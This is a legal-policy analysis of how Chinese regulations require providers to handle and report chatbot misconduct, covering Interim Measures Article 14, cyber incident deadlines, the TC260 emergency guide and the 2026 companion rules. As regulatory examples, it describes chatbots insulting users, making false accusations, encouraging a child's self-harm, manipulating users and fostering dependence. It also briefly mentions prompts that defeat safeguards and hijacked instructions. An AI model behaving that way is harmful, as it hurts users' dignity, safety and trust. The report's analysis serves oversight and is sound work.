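Article 11 requires providers to have a way to refute rumours. If a provider discovers that someone has used its service to produce or spread false information, it must promptly refute the information, keep records and report to the internet regulator. The article does not require the information to be harmful. Read literally, it could cover a user who asked a chatbot to invent a celebrity's death as a joke. It fits less well when the chatbot makes a mistake on its own, because the wording is about people using a service to produce falsehoods.

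### What changed from the April 2023 draft

The April draft was stricter than the final Interim Measures about inaccurate output and correcting the model, but it did not require providers to report illegal output to the authorities. The Chinese law firm Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) compares the two versions.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
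| Banned falsehoods | "False information" | "Fake and harmful information" |
| Output that needs correction | Anything that breaches the Measures | Illegal content |
| Correcting the model | Prevent a repeat within three months | Use measures such as further training, with no time limit |
| Report on illegal output | Not required | Required |
| Users who misuse the service | Suspend or end their service, even for some unethical conduct | Choose from a range of measures for illegal activity, keep records and report |

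Article 15 of the draft required providers to filter the content and gave them three months to stop the model from generating it again, through further training or similar methods. This is hard to guarantee because, although further training can make a bad answer rarer, users can phrase a question in so many ways that one may still produce it. A provider that retrained its model conscientiously could still have broken the rule if the content reappeared after the deadline.

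The limit had the advantage of giving the regulator a date on which to check. Under the final text, the authorities must decide case by case how long a correction should take, though they can still set a date if they order a company to make corrections.

Under the draft, a company that found an illegal answer could have fixed the model within three months without telling the government. The final text allows more time for the fix but requires the company to report the problem to officials. The reporting duty is one of the few points on which the final text is stricter than the draft.

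### Complaints to the company and to the authorities

A person who receives a harmful answer can complain to the provider under Article 15 or to the authorities under Article 18. The provider must tell people the outcome of their complaints, but it decides how much to explain and could say only that it has fixed the problem.

The draft's complaint provision mentioned requests to correct, delete or hide personal information. The final Article 15 doesn't mention them, so it can cover complaints about any output, including an insult or a wrong answer. Article 11 now covers requests about personal information separately.

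Article 18 lets users complain to the relevant departments when a service does not comply with laws, administrative regulations or the Measures. The authorities may therefore learn from users about failures that providers don't have to report. For example, a user could complain that a company has done nothing about a chatbot that constantly invents medical advice, even if no single answer is illegal content. But the Measures do not require the department to reply to the user or to publish what it finds.

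Complaints do not always get false content removed. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found that Baidu's search suggestions linked Li's name to a criminal sentence. Baidu's AI answers then repeatedly stated that Li had received three years in prison. According to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), Li sent the company a formal letter and complained repeatedly through its advertising hotline and a Beijing government hotline, but the false claim never completely disappeared. Li sued and won a ruling that Baidu had infringed Li's right to reputation.

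After receiving a detailed complaint about illegal content, a company can hardly claim that it has not discovered the content. But the Measures do not entitle the complainant to see whether the company made the report that Article 14 requires. If the chatbot gives the same answer a month later, the complainant can't tell whether the company ignored the complaint or tried to correct the model and failed.

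### How the rules apply to five kinds of misconduct

The two reporting duties lead to different results for some of the misconduct that chatbots commit.

| Misconduct | Illegal content under Article 14? | Reportable under the deep synthesis rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Politically prohibited content | Yes | Yes |
| Obscene content | Yes, but probably not innuendo | Yes, including innuendo |
| False information | Yes for harmful falsehoods and false accusations, probably not for ordinary errors | Yes if illegal, unclear for ordinary errors |
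| Abuse of the user | Unclear | Probably |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Probably | Yes |

Politically prohibited content is the simplest case. If a chatbot writes a separatist slogan, the slogan is illegal under any reading of Article 4, and the provider must report it even if the user asked for it as a joke.

Sexual content is hard to classify because the content rules divide it between two lists. Obscenity and pornography are on the illegal list, while "sexual cues or sexual teasing" are on the adverse one. A chatbot that flirts with an adult may produce only adverse content. Its provider could then have to report the conversation under the deep synthesis rules but not under Article 14 of the Interim Measures. This is odd, because the Interim Measures are newer and were written specifically for generative AI.

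False information is harder to classify. An invented report that a bank has collapsed could be illegal because it is both false and harmful, and the content rules also prohibit rumours that disturb economic order. An ordinary error, such as a wrong opening time for a museum, is unlikely to count as illegal content, so the company should correct it but probably doesn't have to report it.

A chatbot's false accusation can infringe someone's right to reputation. Cheng argues that this requires publication, meaning that someone other than the person accused has seen the statement. One conversation can be enough, for example if a user asks about a neighbour and the chatbot says the neighbour is a thief. Xu Wei (2026) adds in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that the damage depends on whether users believe the statement. A false accusation is more dangerous if many people trust the chatbot.

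Xu thinks a chatbot makes private facts public just by generating them, even if only one user sees them, because anyone could have asked the same question. The number of times the facts appeared affects only the amount of harm. This suggests that a provider can't dismiss a leak of someone's medical history as a private exchange with one customer.

An insult aimed at the user is the hardest case. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) reported that Tencent's Yuanbao asked a user who wanted help with code, "Why are you so annoying?" Nobody else was in the conversation. In Cheng's view, this would not damage the user's reputation, because reputation is what society thinks of a person, not how that person feels.

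There are also arguments for treating such an insult as illegal. The content rules forbid producers to make, as well as release, information "insulting or slandering others", so the ban may apply even if only the victim reads the insult. Cheng's publication requirement concerns civil claims for damage to reputation, while Article 14 imposes an administrative duty. The OECD incident database entry *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026) classifies an insulting New Year image that Yuanbao made for a user in Xi'an as harm to personality rights and dignity. The classification is AI-written and has no authority in Chinese law, but it shows that a wider view of the harm is possible.

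A company that did not report its chatbot's insults under Article 14 could defend that decision. It would have more trouble doing so under the deep synthesis rules, because the list of adverse content in the content rules ends with any other content that has a bad effect on the online environment, and a chatbot's abuse of its users probably qualifies.

TMTPost's *《中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见* (2026) summarises a draft law against online abuse that the government released for comment in July. The draft would require providers to act, trace the source and report to the authorities when they find a risk that someone is using AI for online abuse. But it defines such abuse as "concentrated or sustained" infringement of people's rights, so a single rude answer about code would fall outside it. It is unclear whether the law would cover a chatbot that was repeatedly rude without any human intending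 it.

The content rules do not clearly cover encouragement of self-harm. Their list of illegal content includes inciting others to commit crimes, but suicide is not a crime in China. Their list of adverse content includes leading minors to imitate unsafe acts, which leaves out adults. Article 4 of the Interim Measures fills the gap by banning the endangerment of physical and psychological well-being. A chatbot that urges a distressed user of any age to attempt suicide has therefore probably produced illegal content, and the provider would have a very weak argument for treating it as an ordinary quality problem.

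Some conversations contain several kinds of misconduct. National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which an AI chat app drew a ten-year-old girl into sexual conversation and led her to cut her wrists. The app's character continued after she gave her age. The danger to the girl's health would be reason enough for a provider to report such a conversation, without settling whether every message was obscene.

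### Is the trigger too vague?

Critics can fairly object that a company should know in advance what it has to report. "Illegal content" covers everything from a call for rebellion to, perhaps, a rude remark. A cautious company might report so much that the serious cases are hard to find. It might also make its chatbot refuse harmless questions. A less cautious company can call almost any borderline answer a quality problem and not report it.

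The companion rules provide some evidence that vague rules lead companies to withdraw services. Before these rules took effect in July 2026, the providers of Doubao and Qwen announced that they would close their features for building personal AI characters, and Yuanbao's provider had already withdrawn a similar feature. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that the main reasons were compliance costs and uncertain risks. Xue also said the definition of "sustained emotional interaction" was unclear, so companies preferred to suspend services entirely.

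The comparison with Article 14 is imperfect because companies withdrew a product that regulators could easily examine, whereas an illegal answer in a private chat may stay hidden. Vague reporting rules could therefore lead companies to stay silent more often than to be overly cautious, particularly because a report exposes their own failure.

Defenders of the broad wording can reply that regulators need room to act, because chatbots fail in ways nobody predicted and a closed list would soon be out of date. If Article 14 covered only, say, pornography and separatism, a company whose chatbot encouraged suicide could claim that it had no duty to report. Article 16 also directs departments to write more detailed rules for different types and grades of service, so the broad wording was never meant to be final. The 31 risks in the testing standard already help a little, although they define what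 to test for rather than which incidents to report.

This reply justifies some flexibility in the definition of illegal content, but it is much less convincing for the other gaps in Article 14. Regulators could name one office to receive reports, specify what a report must contain and exempt content that a filter blocked before anyone saw it. They could still act against new kinds of harm, and companies would have fewer excuses for not reporting.

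## How incidents are graded and how fast they must be reported

Operators in China must report some chatbot failures within hours, while other failures have no fixed reporting deadline. The deadlines come from the cyber incident measures, which the CAC issued on 11 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. The measures give the operator of an ordinary online service four hours to report a serious incident. But the CAC wrote them mainly for systems that break down, leak data or come under attack, and it is doubtful whether they cover a chatbot that produces illegal text on its own. TC260's emergency response guide covers such a chatbot but is not law.

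### The emergency response guide

TC260's secretariat issued the guide on 15 September 2025 and released it a week later. Its official title, given in China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), places it in a series of "practical guidelines", which rank below even recommended national standards. According to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, the guide is meant for generative AI providers and the "relevant departments".

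Some English descriptions are out of date because they cover an earlier draft of the guide, which was open for consultation from 18 to 31 December 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security*). Werner's *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (2024) summarises that draft and names three categories of incident: content security, data security and network attacks. The final guide has ten categories (MLex, *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents*, 2025). Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) adds that these categories follow GB/T 20986-2023, the national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. The examples below are hypothetical.

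| Category | How it might affect a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Malicious programs | A virus infects the servers that run the model. |
| Cyberattacks | An attacker floods the service with requests until it fails. |
| Data security | The chatbot shows one user another user's conversations. |
| Information content | The chatbot produces separatist slogans. |
| Equipment failure | A cooling fault shuts down the data centre. |
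| Improper operation | An employee changes the model without permission. |
| Hidden security risks | Staff find a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. |
| Abnormal behaviour | Traffic jumps for no known reason. |
| Force majeure | A flood cuts off the servers. |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the above. |

One failure can fit two categories. If an intruder rewrites a chatbot's instructions so that it insults users, that is both a cyberattack and a content incident.

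The guide grades incidents on four levels, based on how important the affected service and data are, how much business the company loses and how much harm society suffers. The same obscene answer could therefore get a higher grade at a chatbot with tens of millions of users than at a small homework helper. Business losses are a poor measure of some chatbot failures. A bot that encourages a user to self-harm may cost its provider nothing, so the grade has to depend on the harm to society, which is harder to judge quickly.

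The response has four phases: preparation, monitoring and early warning, handling, and review. For preparation, Lexis China notes, the guide lists the main actions and refers companies to another national standard, GB/T 20985.1-2017. Werner's summary of the draft suggests what the other phases involve. Providers watch for abnormal output in real time, grade any incident, and suspend or adjust the service according to its severity. Afterwards they audit what happened and run simulations. In one of the draft's case studies, an AI system gave misleading medical information, and the provider had to stop it from spreading and correct it.

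The Lexis China, MLex and Merits & Tree summaries of the final guide describe methods for managing an incident but mention no deadline for reports and no authority that should receive them. Any deadline in the guide would be only a recommendation. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) emphasizes content in its headline, which is fair because the guide treats bad output as a security incident.

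The guide may still matter after an incident. Under the cyber incident measures, a company that followed its emergency plan has a better chance of leniency, and a plan based on official guidance is easier to defend than an improvised one.

### Who counts as a network operator

The cyber incident measures apply to network operators that build or run networks in mainland China or provide services through them. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation of all 14 articles, defines an operator as the owner or manager of a network or a provider of network services. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* (Woo and Chen, 2026) notes that the Cybersecurity Law defines "network" so broadly that companies in almost any industry may qualify as operators.

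The cyber incident measures clearly apply to a chatbot provider. They also apply to the bank from the first section, even though the Interim Measures do not apply to its internal assistant. If the assistant leaked the records of a million customers, the bank would have to report the leak.

The start-up with the homework helper and the developer of its model are both network operators too. Article 5 requires operators to make suppliers of security, system operation and maintenance promise, by contract or other means, to report incidents to them promptly and help with the official report. Some English versions of this list, including Woo and Chen's, end with "or other services", which might include a model supplier, but others, including China Law Library's, do not. Either way, the start-up should put the promise in its contract with the developer, since it may have no other way to learn that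 someone has tampered with the model.

The duty to report incidents predates the measures. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces it to the Cybersecurity Law and the laws on data and personal information, and concludes that the measures add no new substantive obligations. The measures set the procedure and deadlines for reporting and specify what a report must contain.

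### How serious an incident has to be

An annex to the measures divides incidents into four levels, and operators must report the top three. This report calls the levels, from most to least severe, particularly major, major, relatively major and general. Other English sources use different names. DLA Piper (2025) calls the lowest reportable level "major", the name that most other law firms use for the level above it.

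The main figures in the table come from the annex, as translated in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Each figure is a minimum, and an incident generally needs to meet only one of them to receive the corresponding grade.

| Effect of the incident | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
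| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Illegal content on a homepage | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Illegal content on another page | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Illegal content forwarded on social platforms | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| Illegal content viewed or clicked | 10,000 times | 100,000 times | 1 million times |

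Old figures still circulate here as well. *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), from Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO, gives 30 minutes as the lowest threshold for a complete infrastructure outage. That was the figure in the December 2023 draft of the annex, *网络安全事件分级指南*. The law firms that describe the final version agree that the threshold is ten minutes.

The annex introduces its figures with the word "generally", so they are strong indicators but not a complete test. Each reportable level also includes "other" cybersecurity incidents that pose a sufficiently serious threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. An incident that falls below every numerical threshold may therefore still have to be reported.

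Lawyers disagree slightly about whether operators must report general incidents. JETRO and Woo and Chen both conclude that they need not. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) notes that the measures contain no express exemption and suggests that cautious companies report these incidents anyway until the CAC clarifies the point. The argument for exemption is stronger, because Article 4 sets deadlines and recipients only for the higher levels. But DLA Piper warns that other laws may still require a report. Article 14 of the Interim Measures, for example, has no severity threshold.

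### Who has one hour, four hours or 30 minutes

The CAC's explanation, *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), is the clearest source for the deadlines. It separates the operator's report from the reports that officials then pass upwards.

| Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| An operator, if the incident involves critical infrastructure | The department that protects that infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour |
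| That department, if the incident is at least major | The national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | 30 minutes after receiving the report |
| A central government body | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| That office, if the incident is at least major | The national CAC | 1 hour after receiving the report |
| Any other operator | The provincial CAC office | 4 hours |
| The provincial office, if the incident is at least major | The national CAC | 1 hour after receiving the report |

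The 30-minute limit therefore applies to officials. According to the CAC, no company has a 30-minute deadline, and the one-hour deadline applies to companies only when critical infrastructure is involved. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* instead gives the impression that all network operators have one hour to report serious incidents and only 30 minutes for the most critical. JETRO's table also lists the 30-minute limit in the row for infrastructure operators.

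Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure could seriously harm the country or the public, such as a power grid or a payment network. A general-purpose chatbot would not normally count as critical infrastructure, so its provider has four hours to report an incident. The provider of a chatbot inside a power company's control system might have one hour, and a ministry that ran its own chatbot would have two. These are maximums, since the CAC also expects operators to report promptly. They are much shorter than the EU's deadlines for serious AI incidents, which are measured in days.

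The reporting period starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident, according to DLA Piper. That moment is easy to identify when a website goes down, but awareness can come in stages when a chatbot misbehaves. A user complains, a customer service agent reads the complaint an hour later, and an engineer reproduces the answer that afternoon. The measures do not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. A company that counts from the engineer's discovery risks reporting too late, particularly if dozens of complaints were already waiting.

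Some operators must make more than one report. Industry rules, such as those for securities or medicine, apply alongside the measures. An operator that suspects a crime must also report it to the police.

### What the authorities receive

Article 7 lists what an operator must report, and the first two items are the most urgent. The first is the name of the organisation and the affected system. The second covers the time, place, type and level of the incident, the harm so far and what the operator has done about it. The remaining items include likely developments, a preliminary analysis of the cause, clues about an attacker, planned measures and requests for help.

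If the operator can't establish the cause, effects or likely course of the incident in time, it may send the first two items and add the rest later. Sources conflict on the deadline for the rest. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours, while several law firms give only "promptly". The official form, which both Yang and JETRO reproduce, gives 72 hours from the first report. An operator that fills in that form can reasonably rely on the 72 hours, though it must report important new facts as they emerge.

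Operators can report incidents through the 12387 hotline, a website, two WeChat channels, email or fax. Article 6 also encourages other organisations and individuals to report serious incidents, so a user who sees a chatbot producing illegal content on a large scale could call the same hotline.

The form is better suited to reporting a hacked server than a chatbot's bad answers. It has fields for the layout of the affected network, the attack path and any ransom demand, but not for the model's version, the question that produced a bad answer or the number of similar answers in the logs. A provider could put these details in the general description, but regulators would find it hard to compare such reports across companies.

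After dealing with the incident, the operator has 30 days to send a full review through the same channel. The review covers the causes, the response, the harm, who was responsible, the corrections made and the lessons learned. It may be the most useful document for preventing a repeat, because four hours is rarely enough to find out why a model's behaviour changed. It also goes further than an Article 14 report, which need not state the cause.

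Both reports go to the authorities, and none of the 14 articles requires the operator to publish them or notify users. Other laws add duties when personal data leaks. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law, as quoted by JETRO, requires a company to notify both the authorities and the people affected, and to explain what leaked, why, what harm could follow and how those people can protect themselves. The company doesn't have to notify individuals if it has effectively prevented the harm, unless the authorities order it to. This duty applies even when fewer than a million people are affected. A chatbot user whose medical questions appear in a stranger's chat window is therefore entitled to much more information than a user whom the chatbot insults.

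### Penalties for late and hidden reports

The measures contain no fines of their own. Article 10 refers to other laws for penalties and adds that the operator and the people responsible face heavier ones if they cause serious harm by reporting late, omitting or falsifying information, or concealing an incident.

The most relevant fines for a chatbot company are in Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which covers the duties to prepare for incidents and report them. JETRO explains that before 2026, the authorities could fine a company under this provision only if it refused to correct a violation or the violation endangered cybersecurity. They can now fine it for the violation alone. If the consequences are serious, such as a massive data leak, the company faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan. The highest fines, 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for a responsible individual,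 are for especially serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

Yang and Woo and Chen mention much larger fines under the Personal Information Protection Law, of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. A provider that hides a leak of its users' conversations risks these fines, but they have little to do with a chatbot that produces slogans without revealing anyone's data.

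Under Article 11, the authorities may reduce or waive a penalty if the operator had taken reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively limited the harm and reported on time. This leniency is discretionary, but it gives companies a reason to report their own failures. DLA Piper adds that a report may lead officials to examine the company's wider compliance, including its data transfers abroad and whether it obtained users' consent. A company with other problems might therefore decide that it is safer not to report, at least when few people have noticed the incident.

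### Do the illegal-content thresholds cover private answers?

The annex applies its thresholds for illegal content only when a website or online platform has been "attacked and tampered with" and illegal or harmful information spreads as a result. The typical case is a hacker who replaces a newspaper's homepage with a political slogan. Ten thousand views is a low threshold for a popular chatbot, but the chatbot's output counts toward it only if it results from such an attack.

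The attack condition has not changed since the 2023 draft, whose Chinese text says 被攻击篡改 ("attacked and tampered with"). Both Morgan Lewis's English version and JETRO's Japanese version of the final annex keep it at every level. DLA Piper also describes this threshold as an attack on a company's website. Yang's summary mentions only an "impact" on government systems and news sites, which could wrongly suggest that an attack is unnecessary. Woo and Chen leave illegal content out of their list of the thresholds most relevant to ordinary businesses.

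A chatbot's private answers are also a poor fit because each may be worded differently and seen by only one person. A defaced homepage shows many people the same text, so its views and hours online are easy to count. Adding up 10,000 differently worded chatbot answers would make sense if the aim is to measure how many people saw illegal content, but the annex has no rule for doing so. It is also unclear whether the chat window is a "homepage", with a 30-minute threshold, or one of the "other pages", with a two-hour threshold.

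A provider might still have to report under the clause on "other" serious incidents, which does not mention an attack. The incident would first have to meet the general definition in Article 12, which covers events that harm networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and that have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The possible causes include human factors and software defects. A chatbot is a business application, and a model that suddenly produces separatist slogans arguably has a defect that harms the application by stopping it from working as it should.

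A good argument against this view is that the software may be running exactly as designed, with no outage, intrusion or loss of data, and the harm comes from what people read. The annex's thresholds for illegal content also require an attack, and that requirement would hardly be needed if every harmful text counted as damage to the application that produced it.

The official form supports the narrower interpretation. JETRO's reproduction of the form offers nine types of incident, which match the categories in the national standard except that information content is missing. The omission may be deliberate, because Chinese emergency planning has treated content separately before. *苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2023), the emergency plan of Cangxi county in Sichuan, lists content incidents among cybersecurity incidents but leaves the response to a separate plan. This evidence is not conclusive, because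 the county plan predates the measures and the form's box for "other" incidents could cover content. Still, the omission and the attack condition together make it more likely than not that a chatbot's own illegal answers fall outside the four-hour rule.

Other kinds of chatbot failure can be reportable even without an attack. If a programming error shows a million users' names and conversations to strangers, the incident counts as relatively major and the provider has four hours to report it. The threshold for economic loss does not require an attack either.

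### A chatbot that gives prohibited answers for four hours

Suppose a company in Shanghai releases a faulty update to its chatbot at 9:00. When users ask about a border region, the chatbot answers with separatist slogans. The first complaint arrives at 9:40, and an engineer confirms the fault at 10:00. The company tries a filter, which fails, and withdraws the update at 13:00. By then 12,000 users have each received a prohibited answer, and people have forwarded screenshots 1,500 times.

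Under the emergency response guide, this is an information content incident. Its grade is debatable, though "relatively major" seems reasonable. The service is widely used and the slogans are among the most serious kinds of illegal content in China, but the company lost little business and stopped the output the same day.

The cyber incident measures' thresholds for views, forwarded copies and time on a page do not apply, because nobody attacked the chatbot. If an attack had caused the incident, the figures would also exceed the lowest threshold for each of the three. Four hours would make the incident major if the chat window counts as a homepage and the service is a large platform.

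| Cause of the slogans | Are the illegal-content thresholds met? | Does the four-hour clock start? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own faulty update | No, because there was no attack | Probably not, unless this is an "other" serious incident |
| Users share a prompt that defeats the safeguards | Unclear: perhaps an attack, but nobody altered the service | Probably not |
| A hacker rewrites the chatbot's instructions | Probably, if separate answers count together | Probably |

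In the hacker's case, the company should report to the CAC's Shanghai office by 14:00 if it became aware of the incident at 10:00, or by 13:40 if the first complaint counts as awareness. It could argue for 15:00, because the slogans had not been appearing for two hours until 11:00, and the incident may not have been reportable before then. Article 4 requires an operator to grade an incident when it becomes aware of it, but does not address an incident that grows afterwards. If the incident is major, the company's deadline stays the same, and the Shanghai office has one hour to inform the national CAC.

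In all three cases the company must still report the illegal output under Article 14, which sets no deadline in hours. It would also be wise to report the faulty update within four hours. The engineer may not know at 10:00 whether a colleague or an intruder caused the problem, and the measures allow an operator to report before it knows the cause. If the company waits and later finds evidence of a hacker, it may already have missed the deadline. Waiting is even riskier because officials could easily decide that separatist slogans seen by 12,000 people threaten national security and apply the clause on "other" incidents.

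A deadline that depends on the cause is hard to justify when users see the same slogans either way. The best defence is that an attacker who has taken over one service may move on to others within hours, so the authorities need to warn the other services quickly, whereas a bad update affects only the company that released it. That last point is often true of ordinary websites but less true of chatbots, because many apps call a model that another company developed. A faulty update to such a model could spread the same slogans through dozens of apps in one morning, and their providers would need a warning just as urgently.

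## Extra duties for companion chatbots

Chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants have had their own rules in China since 15 July 2026. The CAC issued them on 10 April together with the state planning agency, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator. The rules name several kinds of misconduct that the Interim Measures leave to interpretation, and require a provider to act when a user is in danger. But they do not require a provider to tell the authorities if it finds that its own service is dangerous.

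### Which chatbots the rules cover

Article 2 covers services that use AI to imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and that offer the public sustained emotional interaction, such as emotional care, companionship and support. It applies whether the service uses text, images, audio or video. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) provides all 32 articles in Japanese.

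The rules exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, study tools and scientific research, but only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. A homework helper that just explains fractions is exempt. It may lose the exemption if it also asks a pupil every evening how the day went, remembers the answers and consoles the pupil after a quarrel. The rules do not specify how much interaction counts as "sustained".

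Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, calls this problem "functional drift". People turn to general chatbots for comfort as well as information, and Zhang doubts that drawing the line by type of service can work when a general assistant can also make users dependent.

The companion rules ban verbal abuse of users, but this new ban probably would not apply to the conversation in which Tencent's Yuanbao insulted a user. That user wanted help with code, which is the job of a work assistant.

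The companion rules have two other gaps in their coverage. They do not mention services from abroad, which the Interim Measures expressly cover, and Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), thinks they are unlikely to reach offshore providers. The final text also does not define "provider" and, like the Interim Measures, does not divide the duties between a start-up and the developer of its model. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

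### Misconduct that the Interim Measures do not name

Article 8 first covers political and public-order content similar to that in Article 4 of the Interim Measures, then harm that a chatbot can do to its user. Article 14 adds a ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors.

| Misconduct | Interim Measures | Companion rules |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm | Not named, but within the general protection of well-being | Banned |
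| Verbal abuse of the user | Not named | Banned if it harms the user's dignity and mental health |
| Excessive flattery, or inducing dependence or addiction | Providers must guard against over-reliance by minors | Banned for users of any age if it harms their real relationships |
| Emotional manipulation | Not named | Banned if it leads users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights |
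| Coaxing secrets or personal information out of users | Not named, though privacy and trade secrets have protection | Banned |
| Virtual partners or relatives for minors | Not named | Banned |

The rule on suicide is broadly worded. According to Guo Qian's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), which closely follows the official text, it covers content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm. A chatbot could break the rule by describing death as a peaceful reunion, even if it never tells the user to harm themselves.

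The ban on abuse expressly protects the user, which the older bans on insulting "others" may not. It requires damage to dignity and mental health, so one sarcastic remark from a companion chatbot might not violate it.

Dependence is harder to prove because the rule on flattery and dependence seems to require damage to the user's real relationships, which a provider can't easily see in a chat log. A user who already had no close friends before using the chatbot may be the most dependent, but has few relationships to damage. Manipulation is clearer when money is involved, for example if a virtual girlfriend says she will be heartbroken unless the user buys a more expensive subscription.

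Content that breaches Article 8 of the companion rules is not automatically "illegal content" that the provider must report under Article 14 of the Interim Measures. The opening ban in Article 4 of the Measures refers to laws and administrative regulations, which rank above the companion rules. Encouragement of suicide probably still counts as illegal content, but flattery probably doesn't, even though the companion rules now forbid it in some circumstances.

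### What a provider must do when a user is in danger

Article 12 requires the provider to have users register and supply necessary information, such as their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. During the service, the provider must identify risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy, under Article 13. Article 18 also requires it to issue reminders for heavy use.

| What the provider finds | What it must do | Whom it must contact |
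|---|---|---|
| The user shows extreme emotion | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help | Nobody else |
| The user clearly expresses an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm | Intervene, for example by offering assistance | Guardian or emergency contact |
| The user faces or has suffered a major financial loss | Intervene in the same way | Guardian or emergency contact |
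| The user shows signs of dependence or addiction | Give a prominent reminder that AI generates the replies | Nobody else |
| The user has been chatting for two hours without a break | Remind the user of the time, and again every two hours | Nobody else |

Suppose a man tells a companion chatbot that he can't stop crying and that nothing matters any more. This looks like extreme emotion, so the chatbot must try to calm him and suggest that he seek help. If he then writes that he has decided to kill himself tonight, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the person he named when he registered.

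The article does not set a specific time limit, though "promptly" presumably rules out waiting until the next morning. It also does not mention calling the police or an ambulance, so the provider must decide what to do if the contact doesn't answer. It makes no exception for a contact who is part of the danger, such as a violent husband.

Detection is likely to be the weakest step. The duty to contact someone depends on a clear expression of intent, but people in despair often speak indirectly. Companion apps also host a lot of role play, in which a character may threaten suicide while the user is safe. A provider that reacts to every such line will alarm relatives for no reason and reveal private conversations to them, but one that waits for an explicit statement may miss a user who never makes one.

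The call to the sister is a kind of disclosure that the Interim Measures do not require, but it concerns the user's condition, not the chatbot's conduct. The provider can tell her that her brother is in danger without mentioning that its chatbot had agreed with him for weeks that life was pointless.

Providers must offer a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. The mode must let guardians receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Children under 14 may use companionship services other than virtual relatives and partners if a guardian consents. Article 15 requires providers to give older people guidance and prominent risk warnings, and to respond promptly when they ask for help.

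### When the service itself is dangerous

Under Article 24, a provider that discovers major safety risks in its service must take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service to users, and must keep the relevant records. The article does not require the provider to report to the authorities. Neither City-Yuwa's translation nor Latham & Watkins' article-by-article summary includes such a duty.

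Article 23 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025) required providers that found major safety hazards in a *user* to restrict or end the service, keep records and 向有关主管部门报告 ("report to the relevant departments in charge"). Read literally, this could have made companies report troubled users to officials.

Privacy was a good reason to drop that duty. But the final text also changed the subject of the article from the user to the service, and a report about a dangerous service would have been much easier to justify, because it need not identify any customer and could alert regulators to a fault that other apps share.

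Other rules fill part of this gap, since a provider must still report illegal content under the Interim Measures and large data leaks under the cyber incident measures. But some failures involve neither. If an update disabled a companion chatbot's crisis detection, and it answered 3,000 desperate users with cheerful small talk for a week, there might be no illegal content or data leak to report. Article 24 would require the company to restrict the service and keep records, but it could do both without telling anyone outside the company.

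Article 29 lets the authorities summon a provider's legal representative or principal manager to a regulatory interview if they find a relatively large safety risk or a security incident. The provider must then correct the problem and remove the danger. The article does not require officials to publish what they learn. Officials may learn of an incident from a user, but the complaint channels that Article 21 requires providers to run for users and the public send complaints to the company first.

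### Security assessments and fines

Companion services need a further security assessment in addition to the general filing procedures. Under Article 22, a provider must assess its service and send the report to the provincial CAC office when any of these applies:

- it launches a companion service or adds companion functions to an existing one;
- new technology causes a major change in the service;
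- it has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service has safety risks that may affect national security, the public interest or similar matters;
- the CAC and other departments specify another reason.

Every launch requires an assessment, however small the service, and the provider must repeat the assessment once the service grows to a user threshold. Article 22 applies "when" a provider launches a service, which Latham & Watkins reads as before the launch. That is the safer reading, because app stores must check the assessment and may refuse to list an app without one.

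The assessment covers much that the general tests miss, including how the provider identifies and handles users in extreme situations, and users' ages, time spent on the service and complaints. It must also cover the provider's correction of major safety problems it discovered itself. Provincial offices review the reports every year and may inspect a company that skipped its assessment.

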